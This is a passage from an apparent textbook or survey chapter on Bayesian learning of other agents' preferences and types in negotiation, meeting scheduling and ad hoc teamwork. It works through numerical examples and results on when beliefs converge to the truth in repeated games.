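Bui, Kieronska and Venkatesh (1996), in *Learning Other Agents' Preferences in Multiagent Negotiation*, gave negotiating agents a module that learns other agents' preferences from past interactions. Grouping similar time slots makes this practical for scheduling meetings. Suppose the agents look for the slot that is best for the group and state their preferences truthfully. They negotiate by moving down an agreement tree. At the top they have agreed only to meet, and each branch makes the agreement more specific, for example by fixing the day, then the half-day, then the start time. To choose the best branch, they need to know each other's preferences, which an agent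 can ask for or estimate from earlier negotiations. To estimate them, it divides the possible agreements into regions, such as Monday mornings, and averages what the other agent has said about slots in each region. It can therefore predict the other agent's preference for 10:30 on Monday even if that slot has never come up.

Because the agents state their preferences outright, the learner does not have to infer them from choices and needs no β. If each statement equals the true value plus Gaussian noise and the prior is flat, the average of the statements is also the Bayesian posterior mean.

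Bui and colleagues have agents learn each other's preferences so that they can send fewer messages. Suppose A and B must choose one of ten half-day slots, and count one message for every value stated and every slot named. If they ask first, each states ten values, which takes 20 messages. If instead each names its own favourite, and they exchange values only when the named slots differ, the expected number of messages is 2 + 20c, where c is the probability that the slots differ. With c = 0.7, that makes 16. Agents that have learned each other's preferences can each name the slot they expect to be best for both, so they disagree less often, and at c = 0.2 the expected number falls to 6. A slot that is both agents' personal favourite is certainly the best for the team, but when they agree on a slot because of what they have learned about each other, both estimates may be wrong, and no exchange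 of values follows to correct them.

Bui and colleagues describe communication and learning as complementary ways to acquire knowledge. They conclude that agents which combine the two need less communication on average, and recommend the combination where communication is expensive or where agents want to keep their preferences private. (An agent whose colleague can predict its preferences has kept rather little private, of course.)

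A later version, described in *Learning other agents' preferences in multi-agent negotiation using the bayesian classifier* (Bui, Venkatesh and Kieronska, 1999), implemented the learning module as a Bayesian classifier. This classifier estimates from past cases how common each class is and how often each feature occurs within it, then combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose B has liked 12 past slots, nine of them mornings, and disliked eight, two of them mornings. For a new morning slot, "like" gets a weight of 12/20 × 9/12 = 0.45 and "dislike" gets 8/20 × 2/8 = 0.10, so the probability that B will like it is 0.82. An agent can use such a probability to decide whether to ask, and skip the question when the answer is nearly certain. As in the earlier version, the agents update these models after each negotiation.

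Grouping fails when preferences vary within a group. Suppose B values every afternoon slot at 0 and every Monday morning slot at +1, except the 9:00 and 9:30 starts, which B values at −1. The average over the eight morning slots is 0.5. A values an afternoon 0.6 more than a morning, so it will book the afternoon every Monday, although six of the morning slots would each be worth 0.4 more to the team. More data will not help, because it only brings A's estimate closer to 0.5.

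With little data, A may still do better by grouping slots. Suppose that B's statements about a slot equal its true value plus noise with a variance of 1, and that A has n statements about each slot. If A treats the slots separately, its mean squared error is 1/n. If it groups all eight, noise contributes 1/(8n), and ignoring the differences between slots adds 0.75, an error that statisticians call bias. With one statement per slot, grouping is slightly better (0.875 against 1), and with two it is clearly worse (0.81 against 0.5). Which method is better depends heavily on how much B's tastes vary. If B valued the early starts at 0.5 instead of −1, the bias would add only 0.047, and grouping would remain better until A had 19 statements about every slot.

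### Adding up features

A can also describe each slot by its features and assume that B's utility is a weighted sum of them:

U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

A knows the features f, and θ is the list of weights w. If the features are the day and the start time, B's value for 9:00 on Monday is a number for Monday plus a number for 9:00. There are 5 + 16 = 21 such numbers, but one is redundant, because adding a constant to every day's number and subtracting it from every start time's number leaves every slot's value unchanged. What A learns about 9:00 on Monday also helps it with 9:00 on Thursday. A would notice B's dislike of early starts, which it would miss with half-day blocks. A still needs only posterior means to compare slots, but they are now the means of the weights.

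The assumption fails when features interact. Suppose B likes Monday mornings and Friday afternoons, valuing each at 1, and values Monday afternoons and Friday mornings at 0. The weighted sum that best fits these four values gives all of them 0.5, so A would conclude that B has no preference among them. Giving each half-day block its own value would represent B's preferences exactly.

| What A assumes about B's values | Unknowns | A preference that A cannot represent |
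|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | None |
| Day and start time add up | 20 | Mornings on Mondays but afternoons on Fridays |
| All slots in a half-day are equal | 10 | Mornings, but not before 10:00 |
| Day and half-day add up | 6 | Either of the two above |

The number of unknowns is a fair first guide to how much A has to observe. For example, *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) notes that when buyers' valuations of n goods are linear, the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to n.

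A learner can also assume something between full independence and arbitrary interaction. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) calculate how the degree of interaction affects the VC dimension, a measure of how much data learning can require. A conditional preference network records which value a person prefers for each attribute, such as "online rather than in person", and lets that preference depend on other attributes, such as the length of the meeting. The networks in their study are acyclic, so no chain of dependence leads back to its start, and the learner sees comparisons between options that differ in a single attribute. With n attributes of m values each, the VC dimension is mⁿ − 1 if the dependence is otherwise unrestricted, and (m − 1)n if there is none. For ten yes-or-no attributes, that is 1,023 against 10.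 If each preference may depend on one other attribute, the dimension is at least 19, and with two it is at least 35. These last two figures are lower bounds, so they do not prove that the dimension stays small when interaction is limited, but they leave open the possibility that A could allow for some interaction with a dimension far below 1,023.

The survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2016) describes a similar approach called utility graphs, in which Robu and colleagues model the value of a bundle of goods as the sum of the values of clusters within it. A cluster can be worth more than its parts (a left shoe and a right shoe) or less (two right shoes). If A allows clusters of up to two items, it has 55 unknowns to learn for ten items, compared with 10 for a plain sum and 1,023 for a separate value for every non-empty bundle. But A then has to know which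 items interact, which Robu and colleagues estimate from a database of earlier negotiations.

### Fixed shapes and ranked priorities

*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) combines several restrictions in one Bayesian learner. Opponents negotiate by exchanging bids on several issues at once, such as salary and other terms of a job. A negotiation typically lasts only 5 to 30 moves, and each bid provides little information, so the learner cannot estimate many unknowns.

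The learner assumes that preferences are a weighted sum, with one weight for each issue and an evaluation function that scores the possible values of that issue from 0 to 1. It considers only the order of importance when setting the weights. With n issues, the one with rank r gets the weight 2r / (n(n + 1)), where the least important issue has rank 1. Three issues therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in some order. The learner considers three shapes for each evaluation function: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, and a triangle with its peak somewhere in between. A buyer's score falls as the price rises, a seller's score rises with the price, and someone who needs a particular quantity of goods has a triangle for quantity.

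A hypothesis consists of one ranking of the issues and one evaluation function per issue. With n issues and m candidate functions for each (one for each position of the peak, plus the two lines), there are n! × mⁿ hypotheses. If A and B negotiate over three issues with five candidate functions each, there are 6 × 125 = 750 hypotheses, which a computer can update instantly, but ten issues would give about 35 trillion.

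To update these hypotheses, the learner also needs a behaviour model. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its own best bid and then concedes, so that its bid in round t should be worth about 1 − 0.05t to it. The further a bid's utility under a hypothesis is from this prediction, the less likely the bid is under that hypothesis, with the likelihood following a bell curve. In round 3 the predicted utility is 0.85. Suppose the bid is worth 0.80 under one hypothesis and 0.40 under another. Observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 12 if the bell curve's standard deviation σ is 0.2, but by only 1.9 if σ is 0.4. The learner has to choose σ in advance, much as it does β under noisy-rational choice, and Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that overconfidence here may lead to incorrect results.

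The experiments compared Bayesian learning with two other strategies against the same opponent. Trade-Off uses information about which values of an issue are similar to look for bids close to the opponent's. ABMP bases its concessions only on its own utility. In a negotiation between an employer and an employee over five issues, only the Bayesian learners reached an agreement close to the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain without a loss to the other. A second negotiation, between a dealer and a buyer, had four issues with 30 values each, and the parties had opposite preferences on every issue.

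In Hindriks and Tykhonov's tests, a dealer using the Bayesian strategy ended with a utility of 0.83 and its buyer with 0.76, with or without prior knowledge of the domain. Trade-Off was only modestly worse for the dealer, at 0.78, and slightly better for the buyer, at 0.77. Both strategies did far better than ABMP, under which the dealer got 0.64 and the buyer 0.56. ABMP conceded almost uniformly on all issues instead of trading unimportant ones for important ones.

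For larger problems, Hindriks and Tykhonov also assume that the learner can update each weight and each evaluation function separately, using its current best estimate of all the others. With ten issues and five candidates for each weight and each function, the learner then needs only 100 probabilities. On a ten-issue problem with about seven million possible outcomes, this version performed about as well as Trade-Off and reached a somewhat better agreement, although some of its bids were worse for both sides than earlier ones. According to the survey, several entrants in an annual competition for negotiating agents used it.

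Hindriks and Tykhonov argue that three shapes can represent more preferences than they seem to, because a learner that is still unsure averages over several hypotheses, and the average can have a shape that none of them has. But none of the three shapes dips in the middle, and an average of such functions cannot dip either, so the model cannot represent a colleague who likes to meet first thing in the morning or last thing in the afternoon, but not in between. The weights have a similar limit, since no average of rankings can give one of three issues a weight above 1/2, even if the opponent cares only about that issue.

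The structural assumptions suit teammates as well as opponents, but the concession model does not, because a sincere teammate has no reason to open with an extreme demand. A would misread a sensible first proposal from B as B's ideal. The tests measured only the agreements, and Hindriks and Tykhonov left it to later work to check how closely the learned preferences matched the true ones.

### Lists of types and their parameters

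A list of types restricts B's behaviour as a whole. A might consider three types of teammate: one that keeps mornings free, one that wants its meetings back to back, and one that proposes whatever slot A booked last time. However complicated each type is, A has to learn only two numbers, because the probabilities of the three types sum to one. The short list lets type-based methods adapt after a handful of observations, but it also causes their main weakness, which is that A can recognise only the kinds of teammate that someone thought of in advance. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) also points out that a handcrafted type stands for a whole distribution of individuals, and that most methods ignore this variation when they train a response to the type.

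One remedy is to put parameters inside the types, such as how long a gap the back-to-back colleague will tolerate. A could add a separate type for each combination of values, but with ten values for each of three parameters, four types become 4,000. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this grid approach and methods that keep a continuous distribution over the parameters. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, reduce the computation by keeping one current estimate of the parameters for each type. After every observation, their learner selects one or more types, revises the estimates for those types, and then updates the probabilities of all the types by Bayes' rule as if the estimates were correct.

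Keeping a single estimate of a type's parameter can make the learner permanently rule out the true type, which a full distribution would not do. If the estimate is bad, an action that the learner has just seen may have zero probability under the true type. The type's own probability then drops to zero and stays there even if the estimate later improves. Albrecht and Stone prevent this by giving every action at least a small probability under every type. A type may also have a memory whose contents may depend on the parameter, so when the estimate changes, the learner may have to recompute that memory.

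They tested the method in a foraging game, in which agents on a grid must collect items. Agents can lift an item only if their skill levels add up to at least the item's level, so some items take more than one agent. Each teammate belonged to one of four types, two that choose their own targets and two that follow others. Each also had three unknown parameters: skill level, and the radius and angle of its field of vision. These describe abilities and perception more than preferences, but the method would handle a preference such as θ the same way. Each version of the learner played 500 games with one teammate on a small grid and 500 with two teammates on a larger one.

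The parameters mattered a great deal. A learner that knew the correct parameters of the true type collected all the items in time in 98% of the small games and 79% of the large ones. A learner with random parameters that it never revised did so in 71% and 41%. Wrong parameters often led the learner to predict moves that its teammates never made and to repeat the same useless actions until time ran out.

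Of three methods for estimating the parameters, the simplest performed worst. It moves the estimate in whichever direction makes the latest action more probable, so it loses information from earlier actions. The second method keeps a separate approximate posterior for each parameter. The third searches for the combination of values that best explains the whole history. It completed the most games, but took about 1 second per update, compared with 0.05 seconds for the second. The third method's errors on individual parameters were larger on average, but it found the right combination more often, which mattered more for planning. Revising a single type after each observation worked about as well as revising all four and took a quarter of the time.

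The wrong parameters also misled the learner about the type. By the end of the small games, a learner with the correct parameters gave the true type an average probability of 0.975, while one with random parameters gave it 0.314, barely above its initial 0.25. With the three estimation methods, the true type's average probability was 0.313, 0.401 and 0.482. All of them had given some type a probability above 0.9 by then, so in many games they were confident in the wrong type, even though the true one was always among the candidates.

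A learner can also do without a list. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) represents each teammate's type as a vector of continuous numbers, computed by a neural network from the teammate's behaviour. The network is not given the true types during training. It learns to produce vectors that help predict actions and their value to the team. This approach still relies on assumptions, but they are built into the network's design and the choice of teammates it trained with, where they are harder to inspect than in a list of three colleagues.

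### Informative priors

All these restrictions give some preferences a probability of zero. A prior can make them merely improbable, which allows A to change its mind. Grouping, for instance, has a softer version in which A expects slots in the same half-day to be similar but not identical. Let τ² be the variance that A expects among the true values in a block, and σ² the variance of the noise in B's statements. If A knows the block's average well and has n statements about a slot, its best estimate gives the slot's own average a weight of

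nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

and the block's average the rest. With τ² = 0 this is grouping, and as τ² grows it approaches 80 separate unknowns. Take the 9:00 slot that B values at −1, in the block with an average of 0.5, and let τ² be 0.75 and σ² be 1. After one statement A's estimate will be about −0.14 on average, and after ten about −0.82. The error that plain grouping would have made permanent fades as the data come in.

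A can also base its prior on what it knows about other people. Suppose 60% of A's other colleagues prefer mornings, 30% don't care and 10% prefer afternoons, and A uses these figures as its prior for B in the original two-slot problem. After one morning proposal, the mean of θ is 0.75, so A books the morning at once instead of waiting for a second proposal, as it did with the uniform prior. If B prefers mornings, the team gains 0.4 a week earlier, but if B doesn't care, the team loses 0.6 that it would have kept under the uniform prior. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest building a prior this way, from the average preferences of many earlier negotiators. The survey describes a successor to their method that uses past negotiations to estimate issue weights.

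The choice of prior matters only briefly here, because B ignores A's bookings and A's beliefs soon catch up with the evidence. It can matter for much longer when the partner responds to the learner. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) tested such partners in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, 21 of which have an outcome that both players like best. The learner had a list of ten types that always included the true one, and it chose actions by planning a fixed number of rounds ahead. It usually identified the true type in under 20 rounds, and often in three to five, but the prior could still have a significant effect on its long-run payoffs, in games of up to 10,000 rounds. Different priors led to different opening moves, the partner adapted to those moves, and the two players settled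 into different patterns, which the learner could not always escape.

The ten priors included a uniform one, a random one that nearly ruled out half of the types, and several that favoured types with which the game would go well by some standard. None contained information about which type was true. The random prior made no consistent difference. A prior that favoured types expected to give the learner a high payoff tended to raise the learner's payoff. One that favoured types expected to give the partner a high payoff tended to raise the partner's payoff and also the sum of the two, which is what matters to a team. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism, because the learner starts by acting as if its partner were of a favourable type. The game goes as planned if that is true, and the learner soon finds out if it is not.

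Looking further ahead reduced the effect of the prior once the learner could see far enough to notice a poor pattern and lead its partner out of it. Before that point, it sometimes increased the effect. Some types differ only in what they do several rounds later, so the learner's prior over them affects its opening move only if it looks that far ahead.

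## Whether beliefs converge to the truth

After three morning proposals, A gives θ = +1 a probability of 0.84. If B continues in the same way for years, A's posterior should concentrate on the true θ, A's predictions of B's proposals should become correct, and the team's reward should approach what it would be if A had known θ from the start. One of these can hold while another fails.

The agenda example from earlier shows this. Writing an agenda lowers A's payoff by 0.5, and B gains either 1 or nothing from it. Suppose A assigns a probability of 0.4 to B gaining 1. The team's expected gain is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so A never writes an agenda. B proposes the same slots in either case, so A may learn to predict the proposals perfectly and still assign the same 0.4 after a thousand weeks. A never learns whether B would benefit, and if B would gain 1, the team misses out on a net gain of 0.5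 every week. If B would gain nothing, the team loses nothing.

### A proof for finitely many hypotheses

The posterior concentrates on the true value θ* under fairly simple conditions. Suppose that Θ is finite, θ* has positive prior probability, B's proposals in different weeks are independent given θ, and every other value in Θ implies a different probability of a morning proposal than θ* does. Then, with probability one, p(θ* | h) tends to 1 as the number of weeks grows.

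To prove this, take any rival value θ and write down the logarithm of its odds against θ*. The constant Z in Bayes' rule cancels:

log [p(θ | h) / p(θ* | h)] = log [p(θ) / p(θ*)] + Σₖ log [P(aₖ | θ) / P(aₖ | θ*)].

Each week adds one term to the sum. B's proposals really follow P(a | θ*), so the terms are independent draws with mean −D(θ), where

D(θ) = Σ_a P(a | θ*) log [P(a | θ*) / P(a | θ)].

D(θ) is the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood advantage per observation of the true distribution over the rival one. It is always positive here because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. The mean of log [P(a | θ) / P(a | θ*)], which is −D(θ), is therefore less than the mean of the ratio minus 1. The mean of the ratio is Σ_a P(a | θ*) × P(a | θ) / P(a | θ*) = Σ_a P(a | θ) = 1, so −D(θ) is below zero.

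By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms approaches −D(θ). The sum therefore falls without limit, roughly as −tD(θ), and the rival's odds go to zero. The prior odds are fixed, so they don't change this limit. Because Θ is finite, the total odds of all the rivals also go to zero, so the probability of θ* goes to 1.

D also determines how fast beliefs converge. If B prefers mornings, D is 1.52 for θ = −1 (the opposite preference) and 0.33 for θ = 0 (indifference), so A takes longer to rule out indifference. If two values of θ imply the same behaviour, D is zero and the odds between them never change, which is the identifiability problem again. If they imply different behaviour only in weeks with a free lunch, such weeks must keep occurring for A to tell them apart. With a continuous θ, no single value has positive probability, so A's posterior can at best concentrate ever more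 closely around θ*.

### Correct predictions without the true type

The proof works only if B ignores what A does. If B reacts to A's bookings, the weekly terms are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies*, use an argument that still works in that case. Suppose that θ = +1 is true and consider the odds of 0 against +1. A morning proposal, which has probability 0.88, multiplies these odds by 0.57. An afternoon proposal, which has probability 0.12, multiplies them by 4.2. On average the multiplier is exactly 1. The odds are therefore a non-negative martingale, meaning that they never go below zero and their expected next value always equals their present value. By a standard theorem, they converge with probability one. A's beliefs therefore settle down even if A's actions affect the data, but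 the theorem does not imply that they settle on the truth.

The same paper shows that, on average, the logarithm of the true hypothesis's probability rises or stays the same each week. Its expected increase is the KL divergence between B's actual action probabilities and A's forecast, which is the average of the hypotheses weighted by the posterior. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0, and the expected increases over all future weeks can add up to no more than log [1/p(θ*)]. In the scheduling example that is log 3, about 1.1. Because this total is finite, the divergence must shrink towards zero, so A's forecasts for the coming week become correct even if A never finds out which hypothesis is true.

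*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves a stronger result for infinitely repeated games in which every player learns. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, where a strategy is a rule for what to do after every possible history. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually choose, Bayesian updating eventually lets the players predict all future play accurately. If they also know their own payoffs and maximise them, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

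The compatibility condition, absolute continuity, requires a player to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the players' true strategies. A prior that puts some weight, however small, on the other players' true strategies meets it. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a grain of truth. The condition also covers events that depend on the entire infinite sequence of play, which makes it strict. Suppose A has a smooth prior over all values of θ between −1 and 1, and the truth is θ = 0.5. With β = 2, B is certain to propose mornings in 73.1% of weeks in the long run, but A's prior gives this probability zero, as it does any other exact long-run share. Absolute continuity fails, yet A's forecast for each coming week still converges to the right number. For a team that plans a few weeks ahead, this weaker kind of prediction is usually enough.

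Rational players can predict each other perfectly and still get a poor result for the team. Suppose A and B each choose one of two rooms every week. Meeting in the first room is worth 2 to each of them, meeting in the second is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each confidently expects the other to choose the second room, both will go there every week. Their predictions will be correct, but each will get half of what they would have got by meeting in the first room.

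Albrecht and colleagues extend the prediction theorem to a single learner among agents that need not be Bayesian or rational, in games where the situation changes from round to round. They treat these changes as the moves of an imaginary player, nature, which turns the game into the kind that Kalai and Lehrer studied. The theorem requires that each agent keep one type throughout, that the learner's hypothesised types include the true ones, and that the learner give every hypothesised type a positive prior. After some time, the probability that the learner assigns to any continuation of the game is then within a small percentage of its true probability.

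They also show why this is less than learning the type. In a calendar version of their example, B proposes a morning whenever A booked one the week before. After any other week, B gives up on mornings forever with probability λ, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. As long as A books mornings, the two types act alike and A's belief doesn't change. If A books an afternoon once and B gives up, the odds in favour of λ = 0.5 rise to 5 to 1. They stay there because both types now propose afternoons with certainty. A then predicts B perfectly but never learns λ. Knowing λ would no longer help A, since it could only have informed the decision to risk that afternoon.

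### Types that change from round to round

People don't always keep one type, so Albrecht and colleagues consider agents whose type is redrawn at random every round, as when a person switches between several simple ways of behaving. The usual posterior, which multiplies the likelihoods of all the rounds, can then be undefined. Suppose one type always proposes mornings, the other always proposes afternoons, and a coin toss decides B's type each week. Once B has proposed both, each type has given probability zero to one of B's proposals, so both products are zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

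Noisy-rational choice avoids the division by zero, but A can still go wrong. Suppose B's θ is redrawn each week and is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Half of B's proposals will be for mornings, just as if B were always indifferent, so the product posterior concentrates on θ = 0. A's forecasts of B's proposals are correct, but a morning proposal means that B probably wants a morning that week. The probability of +1 is 0.88, the mean of θ is 0.76, and the team would gain 0.16 from booking the morning. A, convinced that B is indifferent, books the afternoon and misses that gain every time. Combining the proposals differently wouldn't help, because a B whose θ is redrawn weekly and a B who is always indifferent produce the same data.

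For cases where the data do distinguish the types, Albrecht and colleagues propose a sum posterior. It adds the likelihoods instead of multiplying them:

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × [P(a₁ | s₁, θ) + … + P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)].

With the pure morning and afternoon types, each proposal adds 1 to the sum for the type that made it and 0 to the other. Each sum is therefore the number of times that type has appeared, and the posterior converges to the correct value of one half for each type.

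Adding also has a problem when types overlap. Suppose B always proposes mornings and never changes type, and A also considers a type that proposes mornings half the time. Each week adds 1 to the true type's sum and 0.5 to the other's, so the posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3 instead of converging to 1 and 0. The product posterior would double the odds in favour of the true type every week.

The sum posterior would hurt the team in the original scheduling problem. If B prefers mornings, an average week adds 0.79 to the sum for θ = +1, 0.50 for 0 and 0.21 for −1. The posterior probabilities converge to 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14, so even with unlimited data, A is less sure of B's preference than it would be after one morning proposal under the product posterior. The mean of θ settles at 0.39, which is below 0.6, so A books afternoons forever and the team loses 0.4 a week.

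Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution of types if two averages over the history go to zero:

- The average overlap measures how far several types could have produced the same observed actions. In each round where at least two types could have produced the action, it takes the mean probability that the types gave to that action, and it counts other rounds as zero. In the example with the limits of 2/3 and 1/3, it is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.
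- The average stochasticity measures how random the types are, on a scale from 0 for a type that always has one certain action to 1 for a type that picks uniformly. In the same example it is 0.5.

When both averages are zero, every action points to exactly one type, and the sums become counts again. Albrecht and colleagues defend the condition on stochasticity by noting that learning agents usually experiment less over time. They argue that overlap should be low by design, since nearly identical types waste computation. That is reasonable for a short list of distinct types, but it suits preference learning badly, because neighbouring values of θ are supposed to produce similar behaviour. In the scheduling example, both averages stay at about 0.5 however long A watches.

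Keeping a separate posterior for each teammate misses any dependence between their types. Suppose B and C share the school run, so that each week exactly one of them is a morning type. If A keeps a separate sum posterior for each, it learns that each is a morning type half the time and gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, although two of them never occur. A correlated posterior keeps one probability for each combination of types. In every round, A multiplies the teammates' likelihoods together, then adds these products up over the rounds. The correlated posterior converges to the true joint distribution under the same two conditions, but it requires more computation. For five teammates with ten possible types each, A must track 100,000 combinations instead of 50 separate probabilities.

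Teammates can also help each other learn such a distribution. Bui, Venkatesh and Kieronska, whose meeting-scheduling agents grouped similar slots, went on to study teams in which nobody knows the distribution of the uncertainty they face. In their 1998 framework, agents estimate this distribution over repeated interactions and share their estimates. The researchers report that as the estimates improve, the team's utility approaches the optimum for a known distribution, and that the agents need to exchange very little. This result concerns reward, which is what ultimately matters to a team.

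### Whether the prior can contain the truth

All these guarantees assume that the prior includes the truth. This assumption may be easy to satisfy as long as B ignores A. It is much harder to satisfy when B is also learning about A, because each agent's behaviour then depends on its beliefs about the other.

Two Bayesians can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. Suppose A and B each choose between two equally good rooms every week and share a reward of 1 if they meet. Each believes that the other picks room 1 with some fixed, unknown probability. A's prior is equivalent to having seen B 1.5 times in room 1 and once in room 2, and B's prior about A is the reverse. In the first week, A goes to room 1 and B to room 2. A's tally is now 1.5 against 2, so A switches to room 2. B's tally is 2 against 1.5, so B switches to room 1. The week after, both switch back. They never meet,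 and each keeps estimating the other's probability of choosing room 1 at close to one half. Both are alternating every week, but neither considers that the other might be. The cycle would end if either of them once departed from this pattern by mistake, but strictly rational players don't make such mistakes.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this kind of failure is hard to rule out. In many repeated games, players who optimise against suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar's 1996 working paper of the same title explains why no prior can be broad enough to cover every strategy. For any forecasting rule, there is a strategy that chooses Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of at most one half, and Right otherwise. The rule's forecasts of that strategy are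 always wrong by at least one half. A prior must therefore favour some strategies, and the question is whether it can do so without assuming that the players are already coordinated.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, describes the obstacle as a conflict between three conditions on the strategies that the players consider possible. The strategies must be learnable, so that a player facing any one of them would come to predict it. They must be consistent, meaning that each player has a best response among the strategies the other considers possible. They must also be diverse, meaning roughly that the two players' sets of strategies are alike and that each set includes simple variants of the strategies in it. For a large class of games, no beliefs meet all three conditions. The two people in the rooms have learnable and diverse beliefs, but consistency fails because each is certain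 that the other picks a room at fixed odds, when neither does.

The proof pairs each strategy that A might play with an "evil twin", a strategy for B chosen so that, if A learned to predict it, A would see that its own strategy was poor. In the room game, B follows the twin by going wherever A doesn't. Diversity puts the twin among the possibilities that A takes seriously, and learnability means that A would learn to predict it. A's strategy can then be optimal only if A is practically certain that B won't play the twin, which contradicts the assumption that A could learn to predict it.

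The theorem applies well beyond games of conflict. If the players are impatient enough, Nachbar's 1996 version covers every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, including pure coordination games. For Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to be together but prefer different places, it holds at any level of patience. However, Nachbar claims only that failure cannot be ruled out, and does not say how likely it is. Diversity is also a less natural requirement for teammates than for strangers. The sets of possible strategies must not depend on payoffs, so A has to consider it possible that a colleague will avoid A even when this makes the colleague worse off. Teammates who share a designer or can talk beforehand have no reason to accept that requirement.

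*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) places no restriction on the players' beliefs. The game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, but the prizes are things like an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other values them. If the players care only about the current round, two good predictors must both randomise, because a player who was certain to choose heads would be foreseen and exploited. A rational player randomises only when indifferent between heads and tails, which requires the player's utilities to satisfy an equation whose coefficients are the predicted probabilities. After any given history, a player could have reached only finitely many predictions, so utilities drawn from a continuous range satisfy such an equation with probability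 zero.

A longer proof covers players who look ahead. In zero-sum games whose equilibria all require randomising, if the random variations in the payoffs are small enough, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the opponent and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. An outside observer might not notice this failure, because under some simple learning rules the long-run frequency of heads and tails approaches the equilibrium even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

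This result matters less for teammates, because it depends on a game in which being predictable hurts a player, and teammates usually benefit from being predictable. If A and B always meet in room 1, each can predict the other perfectly and neither needs to be indifferent. Foster and Young extend the theorem to every finite game with normally distributed variations in the payoffs, but there they show only that failure has positive probability. Failure is possible partly because the variations can, by chance, turn any game into something like matching pennies. The theorem also assumes perfect rationality, so its argument doesn't apply to a noisy-rational player, who randomises without being indifferent.

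In 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, answered the broader challenge by constructing a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class itself. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that reports whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a threshold, even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about its own next action and then does the opposite, because the program ends up randomising. In unknown environments, agents that best respond to a prior may still perform badly forever, but agents that repeatedly draw a hypothesis from their posterior and act on it for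 a while converge to approximate equilibria. In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the work by proving convergence in Kalai and Lehrer's sense for known repeated games. These constructions show that a rich prior can contain the truth about other learners. No real agent has a reflective oracle, although computation can approximate one.

### When play stops producing evidence

Even when the prior includes the truth, agents need data that distinguish it from the alternatives, and their own choices may prevent them from getting those data. Suppose B makes no proposals, and A can learn how B feels about mornings only by holding a morning meeting. Under the uniform prior, A expects the team to lose 0.6 from a morning meeting, so if A considers only the current week, it never books one and its belief never changes. If B prefers mornings, the team misses out on 0.4 every week.

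Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics*, analyse this situation in general. In their model, the game's payoffs depend on a parameter that is common to all the players and unknown to them. A public system updates a shared belief about the parameter from the observed payoffs, and the players keep adjusting their strategies towards what is best for them under that belief. If these adjustments would reach an equilibrium under any fixed belief, then both beliefs and strategies converge with probability one. At the limit, each parameter value that still has positive probability predicts the same payoffs as the true value for the strategies in use, but may predict different payoffs for strategies that nobody tries.

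In one example, two firms with no costs choose how much to produce. The market price is random noise plus either 2 − Q, which is the true formula, or 4 − 3Q, where Q is the firms' total output. If the firms consider both formulas equally likely, each produces 0.5. Total output is then 1, and both formulas give an average price of 1. The prices the firms observe therefore don't help them tell which formula is true, and their belief stays at one half. If they knew the true formula, each would produce 2/3.

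Each firm earns 0.5 on average without knowing the true price formula, against 0.44 with full knowledge, because their total output of 1 is what a monopolist who knew the formula would choose. If the firms pooled their profits, the same even belief would lead them to produce 0.75 in total. At that output the two formulas give prices of 1.25 and 1.75, so the firms would soon learn from their sales which formula is true.

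Wu and colleagues show that such traps are absent if and only if, for every belief short of certainty and every equilibrium under that belief, at least one parameter value that the players still consider possible predicts a different distribution of payoffs from the true one. This condition holds in another of their examples, in which the unknown is a constant added to the return on an investment. The constant shifts the return by the same amount however much the players invest, so they always learn it.

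Stalled learning is sometimes harmless. If the remaining parameter values agree about all strategies close to those in use, and each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own strategy, the players are already doing what they would do with full knowledge. Concavity rules out a better strategy farther away, where the parameter values disagree. This reasoning does not apply to A's choice between a morning and an afternoon, because there are no intermediate slots through which A could move gradually towards the morning and notice that the team was doing better.

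## How many interactions are needed

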